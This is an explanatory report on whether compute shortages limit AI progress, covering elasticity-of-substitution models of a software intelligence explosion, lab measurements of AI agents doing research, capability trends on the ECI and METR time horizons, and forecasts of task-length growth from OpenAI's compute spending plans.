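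However, researchers can get more out of each experiment by choosing and designing it better or by extrapolating from smaller ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as AI systems improve the methods and better methods yield more capable AI researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It gives about a 60 percent chance that such automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but acknowledges that its results rely heavily on guesswork.

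#### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. At σ = 0 the firm needs the two in fixed proportions. Above 1, it can keep increasing its research effort by adding only one of them. A common formula, here with equal weights for compute K and labour L, is

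research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much research effort increases when a firm adds labour but no compute. The 900-fold increase corresponds to Forethought's 30 systems at 30 times human speed.

| σ | 10× the labour | 900× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 30× | no limit |
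| 2.58 | 4.6× | about 300× | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how much extra labour can speed up progress, but the limit can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought uses a ρ equivalent to σ = 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A shortage of compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after progress had become far faster than it has ever been.

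Humans can become the bottleneck in the same way if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for this case:

maximum research capacity = human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0.5, unlimited compute could raise research capacity to 4 times that of the human workforce if AI can do half the tasks, and to 100 times if it can do 90 percent.

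#### Why the data support both answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the firms bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute.

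They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, by dividing a firm's research compute by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If operations become 30 percent cheaper in a year and the largest training runs become five times as large, a full-size experiment costs 3.5 times as much. The firms spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using compute to replace labour if it was getting cheaper, or that they couldn't do without full-size experiments if those were getting more expensive.

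The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that research compute is their coarsest variable and that it could badly distort the second estimate, because that estimate holds the number of frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI later found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which suggests the assumption is far off.

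The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without bringing AI research to a halt, which is some evidence against a strict bottleneck in raw compute. It is weaker evidence against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, because larger fleets have also had to support larger training runs. Better methods don't automatically remove such a bottleneck. They let a firm do more with its experimental compute, but if the firm also uses them to train a more capable model, each near-frontier experiment becomes more demanding by the same proportion.

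Ho and Whitfill argue that the best way to make progress on the question is to run experiments on research itself. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### AI systems as researchers

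By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research work for economists to attempt a rough calculation of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. In their model, it could if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
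- the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points that a model gains from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about 3× a year. They estimated the last quantity at 6.5 from the relation between ECI and training compute. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

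One estimate of the actual increase compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9 percent, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

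Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure a likely overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But other uncertainties could push the result past the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× a year, as one of the estimates they list suggests, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The 6.5 figure could also be wrong, because it assumes that better methods improve a model exactly as extra compute does, and Gundlach and colleagues' results count against that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues also think each new point of capability now adds more to research than earlier points did. Their calculation is therefore better evidence that acceleration wasn't yet self-sustaining than that it won't become self-sustaining.

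An acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of a training run's compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step can't make the run more than twice as efficient unless the other step improves too.

METR found a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements by human contributors cost more at the start, about $2,500 per 1 percent speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

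#### What the labs measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, and those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

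In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that median use rose steeply from late July and guessed that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the growth was a one-time response to a better model. Either way, monthly doubling can't last long, because it would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day within a year.

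Spending and hours are also inputs to research, and how much they sped up results is harder to tell. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown. Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them, but people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output went into high-level planning. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

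Anthropic's measures have similar limits. By mid-2026 its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In a more relevant comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat human researchers' 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

AI labour also needs compute. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at no more than 1 percent, so at first the agents took little compute away from experiments. If their share keeps growing, they will take more.

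OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. In August, it restricted work on Astra for security reasons. The following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but OpenAI's researchers moved other work onto about 85 percent of the freed capacity. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute was limiting their research. However, a firm has good reason to keep expensive chips busy even if compute isn't the limit.

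## How closely capability gains have followed compute growth

If a shortage of compute holds AI research back, models should improve faster when firms' compute grows faster. The table compares growth in OpenAI's power capacity and in OpenAI's computing capacity, as estimated by Epoch AI, with two measures of the best models from any firm. The scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The growth rates for METR's 50 percent time horizon come from *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026.

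| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power capacity | no data | 3× | 3.2× | no data |
| OpenAI's computing capacity (H100e) | no data | 3.7× | 4.5× | no data |
| Gain in the best ECI score | 0 points | 16.5 points | 12.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Growth in METR's time horizon | about 3× a year | about 10× a year | about 10× a year | few reliable values |

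An OpenAI model held the best ECI score at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the overall gains in 2024 and 2025 were also OpenAI's own. OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but its best score rose by a quarter less. This result depends on the release date of one model, o1, which came out on 17 December 2024. If OpenAI had released it in January 2025, the gains would have been 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

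A trend line through many releases is less sensitive to dates. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the preview versions of o1. The pace was steady, at just under 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which set the latest record in these data in June 2026. Time horizons are harder to track into 2026. After METR published new research in November, Globaia still listed an April figure of about 17 hours as the longest horizon. METR considers measurements reliable only up to 16 hours.

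### The acceleration of 2024

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, 40 percent, in METR's time horizon and dates it to October 2024.

OpenAI's figures begin only a few months before that spring, so they can't show whether its compute growth also changed then. Longer records show training compute growing about 5× a year since 2020, with no sign of a change large enough to explain the acceleration. If ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, compute would have had to grow about 21× a year to speed them up by 90 percent on its own.

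#### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend shapes on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well the curve predicted later models' results. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact pace is uncertain.

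The fourth measure used WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The pattern therefore fits an acceleration driven by reinforcement learning, and suggests that it may not extend to all kinds of work.

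The timing fits less well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a blog post, fitted a line with one bend to METR's results and found that the faster trend began in February or March 2024, at least six months before the first reasoning models. The post then repeated the fit thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95 percent were before mid-May.

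Epoch's ECI scores also suggest that the speedup started early. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models covers both the nearly flat year and the fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain (the 90 percent interval runs from 121 to 130), which could explain some of the difference between the two years.

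Developers may have increased reinforcement learning before they released models that reason at length. Some commenters on the blog post suspected that Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming. Others suggested that cleaner training data explained its skill. These are outsiders' guesses, but a gradual change in training methods fits the dates better than the launch of o1 does.

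*METR Time Horizons* linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning's growth from a small share of compute, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large. The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026. One commenter argued that METR's 80 percent horizons already showed a slowdown, since they seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

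#### Changes in the measures

Part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons came from a change in the tests. When METR moved to its current tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, or from 4.6× to 6.9× growth a year. The new tasks cannot explain all of the acceleration, since METR had already noticed a faster trend from 2024 with the old ones. The ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on programming tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

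### Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025

In late 2026, METR could compare one firm's progress with its internal compute figures. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

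Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8× from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, compared with less than 3× over 2025 as a whole. An outsider who saw only the budget might have concluded that spending and capability sped up together.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considers this figure very uncertain. This AI runs on Anthropic's chips, so a larger budget may have contributed to the acceleration by paying for more AI labour. METR's conclusion about training compute also doesn't rule out that faster growth in experimental compute contributed.

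Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate relies partly on models Anthropic had not released. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace.

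An earlier analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, considered whether an unusually large training run had caused the jump. It guessed from Anthropic's overall compute that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend. The run could still have been large for Anthropic, since, according to leaks, Mythos was part of a new tier of bigger models. If so, the gain might be a one-off. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explanation.

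### Comparing firms

Developers with more compute have tended to have better models, but there are many exceptions. The table ranks five American developers by Epoch's estimates of their computing capacity and gives the ECI score of each developer's best released model as of two later dates.

| Firm | Compute rank, end of 2024 | Compute rank, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, mid-August 2026 |
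|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 155.1 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | 153.1 | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 150.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 133.0 | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 146.9 | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

The rank correlation between firms' compute at the end of 2025 and their best scores the following August is 0.6, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With only five firms, random rankings would produce a correlation at least this high about one time in six. The compute ranks are also uncertain, especially for DeepMind and Meta.

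These firms are too similar in compute capacity for even a large effect of compute to stand out. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that ECI scores rise about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. If each firm's training compute were proportional to its total capacity, OpenAI should lead Anthropic by 2.5 points and SpaceXAI by 6.8. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is almost 6 points wide. By August 2026, OpenAI led SpaceXAI by 5.6 points, close to the prediction, but trailed Anthropic by 0.8, well within the margin of error.

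Meta is a clearer exception. At the end of 2024 it had about as much compute as Anthropic, but a year later its best model scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's. Meta then gained 19.5 points between Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. Its lab's compute quadrupled during 2025, which by the same estimate would account for only about 9 points, so other causes must explain most of Meta's earlier deficit and later recovery.

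When xAI released Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, OpenAI's o3-pro already had a slightly higher score. None of the 23 record-setting models in Epoch's reasoning and non-reasoning trends came from xAI or Meta.

#### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less money for compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. One way to measure a model's lag is to count the months since another firm first released a higher-scoring model. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, was about seven and a half months behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about four and a half. In cybersecurity, Epoch puts the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), from the Chinese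 firm Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models.

In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent money on R&D compute at about a twentieth of OpenAI's rate for that year. The estimate of 4.5 points per doubling implies that Z.ai should have trailed OpenAI by about 20 points, but it trailed by only 11 at the end of 2025. This smaller gap does not show that OpenAI could have reached its own score with a twentieth of the compute, because catching up is easier than leading.

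### Correlation between growing quantities

Compute and capability are almost perfectly correlated over time, but anything that grew steadily over the same years would fit about as well. For the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025, the best ECI score has a correlation of 0.995 with the logarithm of OpenAI's power capacity and 0.997 with the calendar year.

The same problem affects any two exponential trends. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the time horizon by a factor k, then

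ln(horizon) = constant + (ln k / ln g) × ln(compute)

This equation holds exactly whether or not compute affects the horizon, so a forecaster can calculate the slope, ln k / ln g, and mistake it for the effect of compute. Suppose compute grew at OpenAI's recent average of 4.1× a year both before and after 2024. The slope is then 0.8 if horizons grow 3× a year and 1.6 if they grow 10× a year. The effect of compute would be unlikely to double within a few months, so the jump in the slope suggests that the equation leaves out another cause.

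*METR Time Horizons* calls it "a bit suspicious" that time horizons, effective compute and AI firms' revenue all grow about tenfold a year, but leans towards coincidence. Revenue growth has varied, though. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI firms other than Google grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Capability gains can also drive compute growth, because better models bring in money for more chips.

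Comparing growth rates instead of levels removes the shared trend and tests whether capability rises unusually fast in years when compute does. OpenAI's record has only two yearly growth rates, far too few for this test. It would also help to find a firm whose compute changed for a reason unrelated to its research, such as a supplier opening a data center a year late.

Capability and compute growth have diverged in several cases. Capability gains sped up at the frontier in 2024, and at Anthropic after October 2025, without any known increase in the growth of training compute. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 although it probably used less training compute. These cases show that methods can change the pace of progress. They do not show what would happen if compute growth slowed while work on methods continued, which forecasters need to know when budgets level off.

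Anthropic in 2025 comes closest to such a case. Its spending grew less than 3×, down from 5.8× in 2024, but its best ECI score rose 16 points, up from 13 the year before. Its compute growth may not have slowed, though, because Epoch's capacity estimates imply that the number of H100 equivalents it was using grew 5.7× during 2025.

### The lag between spending and release

Firms also pay for compute well before they release the models built with it. After new chips come online, researchers run experiments, train a model and test it. GPT-4.5's final training run alone took an estimated three to five and a half months. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR published its assessment that November.

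A lag between acquiring chips and releasing a model changes how much compute a forecaster should credit to that model, but not the slope between compute and capability, as long as compute grows at a constant rate. If a model depends on the chips a firm had a year earlier, and the firm's compute grows 4.1× a year, a forecaster who counts the firm's current chips will overstate the relevant compute by a factor of 4.1.

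When compute growth varies from year to year, comparing it with capability gains in the same year can give the opposite result from comparing it with gains a year later. The table shows both comparisons, using OpenAI's compute growth in H100e and gains in the best ECI score.

| Compute growth | Gain in the same year | Gain one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: 3.7× | 16.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 2025: 4.5× | 12.4 points | about 15 points a year (to June 2026) |

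Faster compute growth coincides with slower progress in the same year but is followed by faster progress a year later. Two years of data are too few to support either conclusion, especially since moving o1's release by two weeks would reverse the first.

Firms' scores at the end of 2025 have a rank correlation of 0.9 with their compute at that time, but only 0.6 with their compute a year earlier. If compute mainly improved models after a delay, the earlier compute ranking should match the scores at least as well. One possible explanation is that firms with good models bought more chips during 2025, as Anthropic did when it overtook Meta. Errors in the compute estimates could also explain the difference, because Meta, Anthropic and xAI had nearly equal compute at the end of 2024.

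Purchase commitments take longer than spending to affect released models. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If another 6 to 12 months pass between first use of that capacity and a model's release, a contract signed in autumn 2026 would mainly affect models released between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

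## Forecasting task length from compute plans

A spending plan that runs to 2030 covers models that nobody has designed yet, so forecasting their capabilities requires a rule for how much the time horizon grows when compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues derived one in November 2025 and applied it to OpenAI's plans to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI systems that can do long tasks. Rising costs and construction times make such a slowdown plausible.

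### The two equations

The first equation relates a model's time horizon to its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is METR's 50 percent time horizon in minutes, C is training compute, and A is the gain from algorithmic progress. F can be any smooth function. The equation implies that two models with the same effective compute have the same horizon, whether that compute comes from more training compute or better algorithms.

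The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is experimental compute. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up progress more. A larger β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better. The economist Charles Jones proposed this form in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues make experimental compute the only input, partly because they find it plausible that experiments are the bottleneck and partly because doing so simplifies the mathematics.

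In terms of logarithmic growth rates, the first equation becomes

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods improve very fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve very slowly, E^λ outgrows A^β and progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where the two rise equally fast:

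growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

If training and experimental compute also keep constant shares of R&D compute, all three grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

If γ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which kept the ratio between those rates steady. A constant γ means that F is a power law, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this power law continues after 2025, though they acknowledge that past data cannot guarantee it.

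#### Delays and shifting shares

The rule describes where growth rates settle, and settling takes time. Whitfill and colleagues say that methods adjust within months because compute is growing so fast, and only slightly more slowly in a slowdown. By their equation, the doubling time of A closes half the gap to its new value every

12 × ln 2 / (λ × ln g) months

where g is the yearly growth factor of experimental compute. They give no separate value for λ. If λ is 1, this takes 7 months when compute grows 3.3× a year but more than 20 months when it grows 1.5×. After a sharp slowdown, methods could keep improving faster than the rule predicts for several years.

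The assumption of constant shares also matters. Whitfill and colleagues show that the rule still holds if training and experimental compute grow at different rates, as long as experimental compute's share of the total is λ/β times training compute's share, which they consider plausible. But they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would require nearly equal shares, and elsewhere they assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute. With those values, if training compute grew 5× a year and experimental compute 3×, horizons would at first grow about 18 percent faster than growth in total R&D compute implies.

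### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The lines for families built with different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

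The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each model family and benchmark, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). But the largest models fell below the line, so the curve levelled off at the top.

Some of the levelling may come from Meta's use of the same text to train all three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters), which gave the larger models less text per parameter. The developers of the models in METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss and then the smallest amount of compute that could have reached it. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

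The adjusted slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. This is near the low end of the range implied by Ho and colleagues' capability scale. If λ/β is 0.95, R&D compute growth of 3.3× a year should double horizons about every eight months, close to the seven months that METR observed from 2019 to 2025.

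The test supports only the first equation. Methods stay the same within a model family, so comparing models in a family cannot be used to measure how experimental compute improves methods. With λ/β at 0.95, this untested effect accounts for almost half of horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from two families and other theories also predict a constant γ. Both families also predate the large increase in reinforcement learning.

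They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress from the horizon growth that training compute doesn't explain. Their estimate is about 3.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pretraining. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9× to 37×, so the agreement is weak support for the model.

### What OpenAI's 2025 plan implied

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth:

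future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimated this ratio from OpenAI, which had the longest record of both compute and horizon. They took its R&D spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data for 2018 to 2025, assuming it spent nothing on inference in 2018 or 2022. Converting dollars to FLOP required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. They found that compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate on a logarithmic scale.

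The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. It assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate and that compute keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028, and then its growth slows.

With the slowdown, AI systems reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent success on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. For 50 percent success on one-week tasks, it is only two years.

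The delays differ because each depends on how many doublings remain when compute growth slows. If the slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 7 to 21 months, each remaining doubling adds 14 months to the delay. An 80 percent horizon is typically four to six times shorter than a 50 percent horizon, so it needs 2 to 2.6 more doublings to reach the same length. Those doublings add 28 to 36 months, which is roughly the difference between the four-year and seven-year delays.

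#### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers help to improve methods. This version combines labour and experimental compute in a formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and gives labour about two thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year. If this continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. With compute growth of 3.3× a year, the fall would be 42 percent on their numbers. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 12 or 13 months instead of 14.

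Labour changes the answer little because staff grew slowly compared with compute. If a firm that slowed its compute growth also hired fewer people, even this small difference could disappear.

Diminishing returns affect the delay far more. Another version of the forecast, which lets γ fall as compute rises, fitted the test data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and γ did fall. In this version, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent success grows from two years to seven, because reaching a given horizon takes more compute and more of that compute has to come after growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and an upper bound if they increase. The evidence for diminishing returns comes from the same two model families, whereas horizons at the frontier have grown faster since 2024.

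### Converting compute growth into a doubling time

Anyone can apply the rule to a different plan. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool for this, but a short formula is enough when growth is steady:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) / ln(new compute growth)

Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3× a year. Since OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, 3.3× is also a reasonable figure for its past compute growth. If compute growth slows to 2× a year, the new horizon doubling time is 7 × ln(3.3) / ln(2), or about 12 months.

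The result depends on the starting trend. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, after METR updated its tests and newer models continued the fast trend (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The table compares the seven-month trend with a four-month one. The last column assumes that the four-month trend accompanied compute growth of 4.1× a year, OpenAI's average for 2024 and 2025.

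| New compute growth | Starting from 7 months at 3.3× | Starting from 4 months at 3.3× | Starting from 4 months at 4.1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | 7 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 2.5× a year | 9 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 2× a year | 12 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 1.5× a year | 21 months | 12 months | 14 months |

If compute growth fell to 2× a year, the four-month trend implies that horizons would still double about as fast as they did before 2024, while the older trend implies that each doubling would take a year.

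#### OpenAI's later plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. If spending grew steadily from $50 billion in 2026, the February 2026 plan to spend a total of $600 billion by 2030 would imply compute growth of 1.9× to 2.2× a year, depending on how fast chips improve. The July plan, which raised the total to $856 billion, would imply 2.1× to 2.5×. Starting from the seven-month trend, horizons would double every 11 to 13 months under the February plan and every 9 to 11 months under the July plan. Starting from a four-month doubling time with compute growing 4.1× a year, they would double every 7 to 9 months under the February plan and every 6 to 7 months under the July plan. These figures assume that R&D's share of OpenAI's compute stays constant.

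But growth is unlikely to be steady. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027 and its compute per gigawatt keeps rising by a third a year, its compute will grow about 3.3× a year until then, which matches its past pace. At $14 billion per gigawatt, it would spend roughly $120 billion in 2027. To stay within the $856 billion total, its spending could then grow only about 1.35× a year, and its compute would grow 1.8× to 2× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 1.8× is half of 3.3×, so under the rule, task length would take twice as long to double from 2028.

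The next table applies this path to one-month tasks, counting a month as 170 working hours. It starts from METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assumes the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long.

| Success rate | Doubling time before 2028 | Date without a slowdown | Date with half the growth from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | April 2028 | August 2028 |
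| 80% | 7 months | September 2029 | May 2031 |
| 50% | 4 months | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 80% | 4 months | February 2028 | April 2028 |

The four-year delay in the original forecast shrinks to four months or disappears, mainly because the best models were already close to the milestone in early 2026. The exact dates are unreliable because METR cannot yet accurately measure horizons above 16 hours. But they show that a slowdown in 2028 would mainly affect abilities AI systems had not reached by then. With a four-month doubling time, those would be tasks that take people many months or years.

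### Problems with the model

The faster trend since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the rule. Under the rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require R&D compute to grow about 8× a year instead of 3.3×. OpenAI's R&D spending grew only about 1.6× in 2025, according to Epoch AI's uncertain estimates. Even if each dollar bought 49 percent more computing power, R&D compute would have grown 2.4×, and the rule would predict a doubling time of nine to ten months, much longer than the observed one.

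One possible explanation is that F is not a power law. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so models should pass through that range quickly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, so its successors still had most of that range to cross. This could explain fast growth in 2024, but not why it continued after horizons reached several hours.

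Reinforcement learning could also have raised γ, so that each unit of compute lengthened horizons by more than before. If that change lasts, the four-month columns in the tables apply. If developers instead got a one-time gain by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, the seven-month trend could return even if compute growth stays the same.

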